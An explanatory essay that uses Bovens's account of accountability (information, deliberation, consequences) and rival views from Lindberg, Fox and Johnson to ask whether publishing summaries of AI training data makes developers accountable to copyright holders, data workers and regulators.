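# Accountability as Answerability: Information, Deliberation and Consequences, and the Disclosure of AI Training Data

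## What it means to be held to account

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, and the other can question the explanation, judge the conduct and bring consequences. This is essentially the definition given by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the relationship has almost reversed since then, and citizens now expect to call the authorities to account.

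People also use the word more loosely, as a compliment. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, 2014), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, reports that it appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year US Congress between 2001 and 2006. One law of that period, the Syria Accountability Act of 2003, set up no procedure for anyone to give an account. Its purpose was to end what the United States saw as Syrian support for terrorism, along with Syria's presence in Lebanon. In this loose sense an accountable official is a good one, and people who disagree about good conduct will disagree about who qualifies. The narrow sense is easier to check because it depends on who can demand an explanation from whom, and what can happen afterwards.

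In the narrow sense of accountability, an actor must answer to a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, and the forum is a person or body such as a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum need not have appointed the actor; courts, for example, judge people they did not hire. The actor gives the forum an account, which is information together with explanation and justification. Answerability is the obligation to give information and reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. A consequence is anything that may happen to the actor because of the forum's judgement, such as a fine, a lost post, bad publicity or a reward.

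### The treasurer and the council

In an invented example, the treasurer of a small town may spend up to a limit that the council sets each year. One winter she exceeds it by 40,000 euros. In the information phase, she sends the council a report in January with the invoices attached, and explains that a storm damaged the primary school's roof and that she hired a builder the same day.

In the deliberation phase, the councillors call her in and ask why she did not telephone the mayor and why she asked only one builder for a price. She concedes that 25,000 euros of the work was urgent and that the rest could have waited for a vote. The councillors conclude that the emergency repair was justified but the rest of the work was not. In the consequences phase, the council withdraws her authority to spend money without its approval.

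The treasurer's case also shows how accountability differs from four words often used in its place. The first two come from *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of a set of AI principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Responsibility can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, so the treasurer is responsible for the overspend because she ordered the work. Liability means adverse legal implications, and she is liable if a court could make her repay the money. Transparency is the availability of information, whether or not anyone may question it; she would be transparent if she put every invoice online. Responsiveness is attention to what people need and want, and she would be responsive if she had mended the roof because parents had asked her to. Bovens separates responsiveness from accountability because responsiveness feeds into decisions beforehand, while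 an actor gives an account after the fact and faces a judgement on it. In *'Accountability'* (2000), Mulgan observed that writers had stretched the word well past its core sense of being called to account, until it also covered control, responsiveness and democratic dialogue.

To see what the information phase contributes, suppose the treasurer sends no report. The council learns that the money is gone only in spring, when the bank refuses a payment. It can still strip her of her powers, but without knowing whether the money paid for a school roof or went to her cousin's building firm.

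Now suppose that she reports, but nobody questions her. The council might file the report or apply a fixed penalty for overspending. Either way, the councillors have only her version of events. They never learn that 15,000 euros of the work could have waited, because that came out only when someone pressed her on it.

Finally, suppose the treasurer reports and answers every question, but the council has no power to do anything about it. Everyone agrees that she should have asked for a vote, and the next winter she does the same thing again. An honest treasurer might change out of embarrassment, and Bovens would count public embarrassment as an informal consequence, so the consequences phase is absent only if her standing in the town doesn't suffer either. He requires only that a sanction be possible. A council that could have punished her but heard her out and forgave her would still have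 held her to account. Some scholars would drop this requirement.

The treasurer could also provide information without having a duty to do so. In this version there is no council, and she posts her invoices on the town's website because she wants to. Residents can read them, and some will draw conclusions, but she chooses what to post and nobody can make her reply.

### What training data is and who assembles it

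The choice of training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns, is one of the things outsiders most want AI developers to explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two broad stages of training in its notice on model training. In pre-training, the developer splits text into short chunks called tokens, and the model learns to predict which token is likely to come next. In post-training, people rate the model's responses for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the developer uses these ratings and examples of good answers to refine the model.

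Developers get training data from several sources. Much of it is scraped by crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy what they find. A developer can run its own crawler or download an existing collection such as Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages. Developers also license material from publishers and other rightsholders, and obtain private datasets from data brokers and similar firms. User-supplied material is largely people's conversations with the developer's products. Human-labelled material comes from people who write, sort or rate examples, often for pay; the documentation for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. Synthetic material is generated by other AI models.

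A single model may draw on all of these. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, licensed and other private datasets, pages that the company's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, chats from users who allowed it, ratings of the kind used in post-training, and "acquired physical texts". Other models, including Anthropic models that are not on the market, produced some of the data.

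The actor is harder to identify here than in the town hall, because a crawling project, a vendor and a subcontractor may stand between a web page or a paid rater and the finished model. Researchers call this network the data supply chain. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, think developers probably know or control parts of this chain, since they work directly with the firms that produce the data. The developer also decides what goes into the model, so it is the natural party to ask, although it might truthfully say that it does not know how a supplier's subcontractor paid its staff.

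### Who wants to know

Copyright holders have been among the most insistent in calling for disclosure of training data. Copyright attaches to a work from the moment of its creation, so any very large collection of books or images is likely to contain protected works, and creators usually have to enforce their own rights. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book can find out little without information from the company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its template for training-data summaries gives helping parties with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights as a main purpose of publication. How much a summary helps depends on its detail. The novelist wants to know whether the data includes her book, and Shen and colleagues judge a statement that it includes some copyrighted works too vague to be useful to her.

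Personal data raises a similar problem for people who have never published anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the material it gathers will incidentally contain names, contact details and biographical information. Anyone who objects has reason to want to know early, because data is difficult to remove from a finished model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis of a bill on training-data disclosure, described removal as impossible without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers have since worked on "unlearning" methods that avoid retraining, but Shen and colleagues report that these methods don't guarantee what the model will produce afterwards.

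Buyers and users care about the quality and bias of training data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and gave the example of LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset scraped automatically from the web, in which Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material. The committee also described a risk of training on synthetic data. When researchers repeatedly trained a new model on the output of the previous one, errors accumulated, and the tenth model answered a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

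However, training data determines a model's behaviour less than the saying suggests. A developer can give more weight to under-represented views during training or correct the model later, so Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Someone worried about bias may learn more by testing the model than by reading about its data.

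Testing also depends on training data, though. If a model's training data included the questions in a standard test, or benchmark, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Researchers call this contamination, and anyone who compares models by their scores has reason to find out whether it has occurred.

The last group is the people who label the data. Journalists have reported that workers in Kenya annotated traumatic material for large AI companies without job security. Testing a model would not reveal this, because its answers don't show how its labellers were paid or treated. Customers who want to avoid such products, and regulators looking for forced or child labour, depend on the developer's disclosures or on complaints from workers.

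### Why developers hold back

Developers' most common objection is that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its letter on the California bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce, writing for an industry coalition, argued that judgement in selecting datasets is part of what distinguishes providers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill's requirements otherwise modest but shared this concern. It reasoned that facts about each dataset might be harmless individually, but that rivals could combine them to infer a developer's precise recipe. It therefore proposed asking for a "high-level summary" instead of a description of every dataset. The European Commission made a similar compromise in its template, which requires more detail about some sources than others to protect trade secrets. Some developers reject even this sort of requirement. Bloomberg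 Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's AI company had told a federal court that the California law, by then in force, would "eviscerate" trade secret protections.

The other reason is legal exposure, since an admission that a dataset contained copyrighted books or personal details could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may therefore find it rational to break a disclosure rule and accept a modest penalty, because disclosure could bring much heavier liability under copyright or privacy law. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart, because a company with a valuable recipe and a company with something to hide will both say that the information is confidential. A forum with the power to inspect the data privately could tell the difference.

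Industry groups also doubt that the information would do much good. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a model trained on certain data will not necessarily perform well at a given task. Even Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the California bill, warned that disclosures written for engineers could be virtually useless to everyone else, and said the right format depended on which audience the legislators had in mind.

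Oakland Privacy was asking about readers, but readers are not a forum just because they can read a disclosure. When a developer posts a summary of its training data, the novelist, the benchmark researcher and the data worker can all read it, much as residents could read the treasurer's invoices. Some of them may be entitled to ask for more, and there may be a body that can judge the answer and act on it, but it is also possible that nobody has these powers. Does publishing information about training data make a developer accountable?

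## The three phases and what each requires

If Bovens is right, publishing information does not by itself make a developer accountable. He treats open government and freedom of information as prerequisites for accountability because they may give a forum the material it needs, but nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes. His other requirements come from older ideas about what it means to give an account.

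### From counting to answering

The English word "account" has long meant both a count and a story. Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, trace it to the Domesday survey, where it stood for the French *comptes à rendre*, accounts to render. The survey listed property, and William's landowners also swore oaths of fealty. By the early twelfth century, the English crown governed through central audits and twice-yearly accounts. Bovens (2010) reports in *Two Concepts of Accountability* that the political scientist Melvin Dubnick interprets the oaths as the king's admission that landowners were free agents who could accept a duty to explain themselves when he asked.

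*Accountabilities* (Day and Klein, 1987), as summarised in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), traces modern accountability to two separate traditions. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost could face a jury trial and possibly death or exile. The managerial tradition began with estates, where a steward managed the property and an auditor checked that his accounts were true and accurate. The auditor had clear standards to apply, whereas Athenians could disagree about what good conduct was, so an official had to persuade them. An account of training data may need to be both accurate and persuasive, because the stated number of images in a dataset is either correct or incorrect, but whether the developer should have used them is open to argument.

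The political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into two parts in a chapter of *The Self-Restraining State* (1999), a book about new democracies where elections had not ended corruption and the abuse of power. The first part is answerability, officials' obligation to tell people what they are doing and explain it. The second is enforcement, the capacity to sanction officials who violate their duties. In his formula, A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its actions, justify them and suffer punishment for misconduct. The formula covers future actions as well as past ones, whereas Bovens limits accountability to what the actor has already done.

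A year later, Mulgan objected that the word "accountability" was being stretched. He questioned uses that blur it with control, responsiveness and dialogue, and its application to the internal side of officials' behaviour, where no outsider calls anyone to account. He thought that each extension could weaken the importance of external scrutiny. As Cranefield and Oren quote him, the purpose of the core practice is to make subordinates act "in accordance with the wishes of their superiors". Bovens also requires an outside questioner, but one who need not be a superior. He also separates accountability from control in general, since a direct order or a budget cut can steer people without anyone explaining anything.

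### The seven conditions

Bovens wrote his 2007 article about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits but had no shared way to establish whether these existed. He wanted a yes-or-no test of whether something is accountability at all, and he kept this separate from the question of whether it works well. A relationship passes the test when it meets seven conditions:

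1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Conditions 1 to 4 describe the information phase, 5 and 6 the deliberation phase, and 7 the consequences phase. Bovens put judgement in the last phase with sanctions, but it is clearer to separate the two because a forum can reach a judgement and do nothing about it.

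The relationship has to be with a specific forum, so Bovens excludes explanations that an actor offers at random. He considers it an open empirical question whether the general public counts as a forum, because the public often cannot judge or sanction and may have no clear boundaries. Dutch and British school inspectors, for example, publish their reports online, where parents, journalists and local councils can compare schools. Bovens found little evidence that many parents complained or moved their children because of the reports, although head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves publicly. A training-data summary on a company's website has a similar audience.

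A forum also needs some claim on the actor. Bovens and colleagues, drawing on a later book by Mulgan, give two possible grounds for this claim. Under the principle of ownership, citizens may demand answers from their representatives because the representatives exercise power on their behalf. Under the principle of affected rights and interests, people may demand answers from a government or firm that harms them, for instance by polluting their surroundings. Voters delegate no power to an AI developer, so a novelist or data worker who wants answers has to base the claim on the effects of the developer's actions.

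Organisations usually face several forums at once, and each may apply its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums he distinguishes are courts, professional associations, political forums such as parliaments, administrative bodies such as auditors, and social forums such as interest groups. Forums in turn face what he calls the problem of many hands. Outsiders can rarely tell who in an organisation did what, because decisions pass through committees whose members leave before the results appear.

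A forum can deal with the problem of many hands by treating the organisation as one actor, by calling its head to answer for everyone, by holding any member liable for the whole, or by judging each person's contribution. Judging each contribution is the fairest approach. In the case of the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would distinguish a director who ordered secret accounts from a statistician who only processed data. It also takes the most work, which is why courts and regulators often hold the organisation itself to account. With training data they have another reason to do so, because suppliers and subcontractors involve many more people.

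The obligation is the loosest of the conditions. It can come from a law, a contract or a hierarchy, but Bovens also accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit. In his later paper he wrote that the actor "is, or feels, obliged". He excludes only the actor that is free to give whatever account it likes. In practice the line is hard to draw. A developer has bound itself to some degree if it has promised an outside auditor access to its records and would be embarrassed to withdraw the offer, but not if it posts a page when it suits the company and can take it down again. In cases between these, the answer depends on what people inside the company feel, which outsiders have no good way to find out. Bovens and colleagues later added the category of quasi-voluntary accountability for organisations that are formally free but have little choice in practice, and so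 adopt their own rules to forestall regulation.

Explaining and justifying go beyond informing. Bovens contrasts an account with propaganda and with information or instructions for the general public. An aeroplane safety card, for instance, informs passengers without accounting for anything the airline has done. A developer's claim that it chooses data responsibly is publicity, and a list of the sites it crawled is information. The list becomes part of an account when the developer also gives its reasons, for example why it continued to crawl a site whose owner had objected. Bovens is slightly inconsistent about whether an account requires justification. He includes it without qualification in his list of conditions, but in describing the information phase he says only that it is often involved, especially after failures.

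Finally, the account must concern the actor's own conduct, such as its finances, its procedures, the legality of its decisions or the quality of what it produces. A token count becomes an account of conduct only when the actor also explains the choices that produced the dataset. The conduct must also be in the past, though Bovens admits that the line is not always clear. For example, a parliamentary committee may make a minister explain her position before she goes to Brussels to negotiate, and make her change it if the committee is not convinced.

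### What the right to question adds

In the deliberation phase the forum chooses the questions, whereas an organisation that writes a report chooses which ones to answer. Bovens says the forum may question the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. A regulator questions the information when it asks whether a developer's list of sources is complete, and the conduct when it asks why the developer thought it could use those sources. Even a perfect list wouldn't answer the second question.

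Discussion can also change what each side wants. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) quotes public administration scholars Thomas Schillemans and Gijs Jan Brandsma on how a principal may learn to articulate its preferences during such exchanges while the agent learns what the principal really wants done. Kun observes that work on AI concentrates on the request for information and the response, and often leaves out the discussion.

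Judgement requires a standard, and forums differ in how clear their standards are. Courts work from statutes and precedents, so Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. Political forums can decide their criteria after the event. In a 2005 chapter, Bovens described how Derek Lewis, head of the British Prison Service, met almost all the performance targets in his contract but lost his job after IRA prisoners escaped. The escape was politically sensitive, so Lewis was held accountable by a standard that was not in his contract.

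Bovens requires only that the forum be able to ask questions, just as he requires only that sanctions be possible. A forum that reads a satisfactory report and asks nothing is therefore still in an accountability relationship. But an outside observer can't distinguish its silence from that of a public with no right to ask. The absence of challenges to a disclosure is thus poor evidence for or against accountability unless one knows who could have challenged it.

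### What counts as a consequence

Bovens agrees with Mulgan and the political scientist Kaare Strøm that accountability requires a possible sanction. Without one, he thinks, there is only "non-committal provision of information". But requiring actual punishment would miss the effects of anticipation. Bovens notes that many actors foresee a negative evaluation and adjust their policies in advance, so a sanction can work without anyone imposing it.

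Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because forums also approve and reward, and partly because of ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries ombudsmen cannot formally sanction anyone, but they can be very effective at securing redress. To include them, he drops the assumption that the forum itself must impose the consequences. After an ombudsman or audit office exposes waste and suggests improvements, parliament can put pressure on the minister, who can put pressure on the head of the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability because the forum has no direct authority over the actor but reports to someone who does.

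Formal consequences include fines, disciplinary measures, civil remedies and criminal penalties. Other consequences rest on unwritten rules, as when a parliament calls for a minister's resignation. A forum with a veto can also block or amend the actor's decision. Bovens's main example of an informal consequence is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption. She had to answer before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, both of which had formal powers. Apart from anything the judges might decide, the bad publicity from the process wrecked her public image and career. In Bovens's view, even having to give an account in front of television cameras can count as a consequence.

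Consequences can also benefit the people the actor harmed. Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from work on social accountability: redress (correcting the error), sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and guarantees that the harm will not recur, such as better laws, training or monitoring. A writer whose book a developer copied without permission might care more about compensation or removal than about a fine paid to the state.

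If bad publicity is enough, this condition excludes very little, because almost any well-known company "may face consequences" for almost anything it publishes. The specific forum and the obligation to answer it are then the main things that separate accountability from public relations. Lindberg (2013) takes a narrower view and, according to Kun, counts only the sanction for failing to answer or answering inadequately.

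### Virtue and mechanism

By 2010 Bovens had named the loose sense of the word "accountability as a virtue" and the narrow sense "accountability as a mechanism". Scholars in the United States more often study the virtue, and they see an accountability deficit as bad behaviour. Those in Britain, Australia, Canada and continental Europe more often study the mechanism, and they see a deficit as a missing or broken arrangement. In this second view, an official who behaves impeccably but answers to nobody still has a deficit.

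The two uses also lead to different research. Researchers who study the virtue try to explain why some organisations behave better than others, while those who study the mechanism examine how an arrangement such as an audit or a hearing affects the actor's behaviour. Bovens's example of the former is the Global Accountability Framework, which the charity One World Trust developed to score large international organisations on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. Each year it ranked 30 of them in a league table, ten each from the intergovernmental, non-governmental and corporate sectors. Ranking AI developers by how much they disclose would likewise measure a virtue. It could show which company was most open without establishing that any of them had to answer to anyone.

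Bovens finds the same split in a debate of the 1930s and 1940s between two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Friedrich relied on officials' own sense of responsibility and their loyalty to professional standards. Finer insisted on "an arrangement of correction and punishment", up to and including dismissal. Bovens considers these positions complementary. A forum needs some idea of good conduct to judge anyone, and ideas of good conduct have little force if officials never have to answer for ignoring them.

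### Three tests of an arrangement

Once it is clear that a relationship counts as accountability, there remains the matter of whether it does any good. Bovens gives three purposes that accountability can serve, each with its own test. Under the democratic test, an arrangement is good if it helps elected bodies to monitor the executive and change its behaviour. Under the constitutional test it is good if it prevents or uncovers abuses of power. Under the learning test it is good if feedback from outside makes the actor better at achieving results that society wants. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, turned each test into questions about the separate phases. In simplified form, they are:

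| Test | Information phase | Deliberation phase | Consequences phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Do elected bodies learn what the actor did and what it led to? | Does the debate concern whether the actor met their standards? | Does the actor have enough incentive to follow their agenda? |
| Constitutional | Can the forum investigate well enough to tell whether the actor kept to the law? | Does the forum have a reason to press the actor about it? | Are the sanctions credible enough to punish and deter? |
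| Learning | Do the actor and the people it serves get an accurate, timely picture of its performance? | Do they have a continuing dialogue that makes a difference? | Is the forum strong enough to matter, yet safe enough that the actor doesn't become defensive? |

They tried the questions on the oversight boards of eight Dutch executive agencies, which carry out government tasks at some distance from their ministries. The minister appoints the board members, who meet the agency's managers about every two months. The information phase worked well, since the boards saw all major policy documents while they could still influence decisions. In discussion, the boards focused more on future risks than on past performance, and in conflicts with the ministry they tended to side with the managers. They preferred giving informal advice to using their formal powers. One manager described the board's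 input as "mostly feedback for management".

The boards came closest to passing the learning test. They did poorly on the other two, because a board that protects its agency from the minister provides little democratic control and few checks on power. The tests conflict partly because the constitutional test favours a forum that officials fear, and officials who fear the forum are less likely to admit mistakes and learn from them. An arrangement can also demand too much of an actor, which Bovens and colleagues call overload. The signs they look for are heavy demands on officials' time, contradictory criteria, standards far beyond normal good practice, and rules that encourage people to pursue the wrong goal. Other scholars they cite describe an accountability trap, in which organisations under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums but not necessarily at their jobs.

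All of these tests assume a public body, so they need some adjusting for an AI company. The democratic test fits least well because Parliament has not delegated a task to the developer, although it can pass a disclosure law and empower a regulator to enforce it. The constitutional test is easier to apply if one asks whether the forum can detect and deter unlawful uses of data. The learning test becomes whether having to answer makes the developer handle its data better.

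### The phases as a chain

A failure in any phase can leave the later ones without what they need. Kun represents this with a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each possible next move depends only on the current state. The chain begins when a person delegates a task to an AI system. A forum asks for an explanation, the system or the party responsible for it responds, the two sides discuss the response, and the forum judges and perhaps sanctions. The final state is an update to the system, which Kun includes because he thinks the real purpose of accountability is better behaviour in future.

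The phases need not follow a fixed order. A forum that cannot yet reach a judgement can return to the discussion or request more data, and it can sanction a refusal to respond. Kun illustrates this with an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates. Outside researchers checked, among other things, whether the company correctly applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a group as harmed if its hiring rate is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The researchers requested information, evaluated it among themselves and then requested more, repeating this process more than once. They had agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problems before they published, and the company passed the audit. Kun considers this a good example of accountability, even though the audit skipped the state of debate and the only sanction was the announcement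 of the results.

Kun assigns no probabilities to the moves, so the numbers here are invented. A regulator asks 100 developers to explain how they chose their training data, and 50 send the information. The regulator examines 40% of those replies, or 20, and 30% of the examinations, or 6, lead to a consequence such as a fine or a correction. The chance that a request leads to a consequence is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

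Suppose the regulator now repeats its request to the 50 developers that did not reply, and half of them answer. The chance that information comes is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of a consequence rises to 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.09. Changing one number at a time shows how much each phase limits the result:

| Change | Information comes | Regulator examines it | Something follows | Chance of a consequence |
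|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| One repeated request | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Every developer replies | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Regulator examines every reply | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Something always follows | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, a law that made every developer disclose would double the chance of a consequence, but the regulator would examine only 40 of the 100 disclosures, and 12 of those would lead to a consequence. The other 28 would not be failures if the developers had done nothing wrong, so a high chance of a consequence is not in itself a sign of success. A low chance does not prove that accountability is absent either, because Bovens's definition concerns what the forum is able to do, while the chain shows how often the forum does it.

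The calculation also assumes that a developer's past silence doesn't affect whether it replies later. If the 50 silent developers had something to hide, they might ignore the second request too, and the figure would stay at 0.06. More importantly, the phases influence one another. Schillemans and Brandsma measure them separately, as the three dimensions of an "accountability cube", but a developer that expects no consequences has less reason to reply. If a stricter regulator raises the chance that a consequence follows an examination from 0.3 to 0.6, and nothing else changes, the overall chance of a consequence doubles to 0.12. If the prospect of a penalty also persuades more developers to reply, raising the chance of getting information to 0.7, the overall chance rises to 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.17.

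## Disputes over sanctions, transparency and outcomes

Some scholars think accountability does not require consequences. For them, it is enough that the actor has reported, explained itself and debated its conduct with the forum. A parliament that could question an AI company about its training data, but do nothing else, would on this view still be able to hold the company to account.

### Whether the forum must be able to punish

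The best argument for leaving sanctions out of accountability is that fear of punishment makes people less honest. *Accountability Keywords* (Fox, 2022) describes approaches that encourage people to admit honest mistakes without punishment, for example after medical errors. A nurse who expects to lose her job over a wrong dose has a reason to hide it, and if she does, the hospital learns nothing from the error. South Africa did something similar after apartheid, when it gave human rights violators amnesty in exchange for credible public confessions. It seems odd to say that a hospital or a country gives up on accountability when it waives punishment to get a truthful account.

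Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, separates the right to punish an actor for what it did from the right to punish it for refusing to explain, although he does not discuss these cases. Only the second is essential to accountability, though the first gives a principal more leverage. His definition requires an agent with some discretion and an area in which it must answer to a principal. The principal must have the right to demand information and justification, and the right to sanction the agent if it fails to provide them.

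The South African amnesty fits this definition well. Violators received amnesty in exchange for confessing, so those who kept silent had no claim to it. A hospital can likewise forgive a nurse for giving the wrong dose and still discipline one who conceals the error. Both examples show that accountability can exist without punishment for the conduct, though both still penalize silence.

Lindberg argues against removing that penalty too. In 2000, Smulovitz and Peruzzotti described a "societal accountability" in which citizens' groups and the media have no right to sanction anyone. Lindberg objects that without such a right, officials need to disclose only what they are comfortable disclosing, and so hold themselves to account only as much as they like. The objection is sound, but he does not apply it consistently. He includes societal accountability among his own twelve types of accountability,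 even though he admits that its principals are more or less self-appointed and that the arrangement rests on voluntary action. He could defend including it only by counting bad publicity as a sanction for silence, and then Smulovitz and Peruzzotti's groups would often have a sanction.

Lindberg and Bovens also disagree about what the sanction is for. Bovens, like Mulgan and Strøm, makes a possible sanction part of the concept of accountability, and he ties it to the forum's judgement of the conduct. He therefore had to widen "sanctions" to "consequences" to include ombudsmen. Lindberg ties the sanction to withholding information, and he does not need the wider term because an ombudsman can typically go to court when an official does this.

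In most public disputes the two definitions give the same result, because a bad answer can damage the actor's reputation and Bovens accepts that as a consequence. They come apart when the hearing is private. Suppose a regulator questions a developer behind closed doors, to protect trade secrets, and may not publish what it hears:

| What the regulator can do | Reporting and debate suffice | Lindberg | Bovens |
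|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions, and nothing more | Accountability | Not accountability | Not accountability |
| Ask questions, and fine the developer for silence | Accountability | Accountability | Probably not |
| Ask questions, and fine the developer for silence or misuse of data | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Fine the developer for misuse of data, with no right to an explanation | Not accountability | Not accountability | Not accountability |

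The second row matters most for AI companies, since trade secrecy is their main argument against publishing. Lindberg's version seems better here because the developer in that row has to justify itself to someone who can press it for answers, while a developer that only publishes a web page does not. If a bad answer has no consequences, the arrangement is weak, but saying it involves no accountability would treat it the same as the web page. Bovens's stricter condition is more useful for judging whether an arrangement is likely to change what developers do.

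In the last row, ordinary speech departs from all three definitions. Fox points out that defendants in the United States may decline to testify, yet people still say a convicted criminal has been held to account. Mobs and assassins also punish people without hearing them. He therefore doubts that answering is as central to the concept as many writers suggest. A trial is a weaker counterexample than a mob, because the defendant still has a protected chance to explain and must appear before a forum that hears evidence and reaches a judgement. A mob offers none of this, so if mob punishment counts as accountability, the word means no more than punishment.

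Fox's other difficult case is Richard Nixon, who resigned as US president when Congress was about to charge him with abuses of power. His successor pardoned him, and he never stood trial or answered for his crimes. Fox calls this partial accountability and suggests that it is often the most one can expect. Lindberg resists treating the concept itself as a matter of degree. He asks why, if four conditions can make up for a missing fifth, three couldn't make up for two missing ones.

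Lindberg notes that an additive index of accountability lets a high mark on one attribute offset a zero on another, while a multiplicative index makes every attribute necessary. If a developer scored 1 for the information it supplies, 0 for how far anyone may question it, and 0.5 for possible consequences, the average would be 0.5 but the product would be 0. The product is the better guide to whether accountability exists. Arrangements that have every attribute can still be stronger or weaker than one another, and Lindberg allows for such comparisons within each of his types. Nixon was accountable to Congress in this sense, but the process stopped before he had to answer.

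### Whether Bovens added anything

Lindberg's more general complaint about Bovens and his colleagues at Utrecht is that their "change of words offers nothing new to the classic definition". In that definition, a principal, such as the voters, transfers power to an agent, such as a government, and needs some way to hold it accountable. Lindberg argues that recasting the two as a "forum" and an "actor" in a "social relation" blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. He had counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability", and thought another vocabulary made it harder for scholars to compare their findings. He also accuses the Utrecht school of misunderstanding "sanction" to mean only punishment.

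Some of this criticism is fair. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, admires Bovens's definition but describes it as a careful statement of a consensus view, whose elements "appear and reappear" in other writers. The complaint about "sanction" is weaker, since Lindberg himself explains the core right as a right "to punish a failure" to inform or justify.

Unlike "principal", the word "forum" covers bodies that never delegated anything to the actor. Lindberg's timeline begins when the principal transfers decision-making power to the agent, yet his own list of types includes courts that hold businesses to account for obeying the law, and no court gave those businesses their power. Data-protection authorities and copyright courts likewise delegated nothing to AI developers, so a theory that begins with delegation does not easily explain why developers should answer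 to them. Bovens's definition may contain no new element, but it fits this subject better than the older wording because it requires only an obligation.

### Whether openness leads to accountability

People who ask for training data to be public often expect publicity alone to make developers behave better. Lindberg quotes an early version of this idea, Jeremy Bentham's principle that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". In 1913 Louis Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, called sunshine the best disinfectant, and Fox recalls the less famous half of the remark, in which he called electric light "the best policeman". The second image adds the idea of deterring abuses as well as cleaning them up afterwards. A developer that must list its sources, for example, may avoid a pirate library simply because it does not want the name on the list.

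This is the strongest argument for relying on openness, because such deterrence works without a hearing. But the developer must expect that somebody will read the list, understand it and react. In a review of the evidence, U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, observes that people generally assume citizens, governments or markets will use better information to hold institutions to account, but that the link "is not always straightforward" in practice. Bovens's conceptual explanation is that transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. Fox adds that naming and shaming works only on a target that is vulnerable to it, since "one cannot shame the shameless".

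Johnson, an ethicist of technology, describes a further weakness of disclosure. Whoever discloses something decides what to reveal and in what form, so the result may omit information that a forum needs to judge a bad decision. She was writing about algorithms, and found that people often treat transparency and accountability as the same thing. Because programmers cannot fully trace how machine-learning systems reach their results, researchers and officials have concentrated on making the systems explainable. She thinks they should pay more attention to who must answer, to whom, and by what norms. Her point applies even more directly to training data, because the people who chose to download a collection of books can explain why without any new technique.

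Fox distinguishes accounts of accountability that require only answerability from those that also require tangible consequences, such as sanctions, remedy or compensation. Answerability goes beyond transparency because it gives openness what he calls a "hard edge". At a national health conference in Lima in 2004, for example, the Indigenous health campaigner Gloria Corimayhua questioned Peru's health minister, Pilar Mazzetti, in the final plenary. Corimayhua could choose what to ask, and the minister had to respond in front of the audience. Fox contrasts this exchange with the many public events in Latin America at which officials report their claimed achievements without independent assessment. A developer's summary of its training data resembles those events if readers cannot question it.

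Publication can still be a step towards accountability. Johnson disputes Bovens's definition of accountability, arguing that it describes settled practices, in which actor and forum both accept that the actor owes an explanation. She imagines residents who demand to know what chemicals a factory is releasing into their water, and a company that refuses because no law requires it to tell them. Simply saying that the company is not accountable seems wrong to her, because an actor could then escape accountability by denying that it owes an explanation, and nobody could ever defy accountability. She suggests that such demands may show accountability developing, since repeated calls for an explanation can help create the belief that companies owe one.

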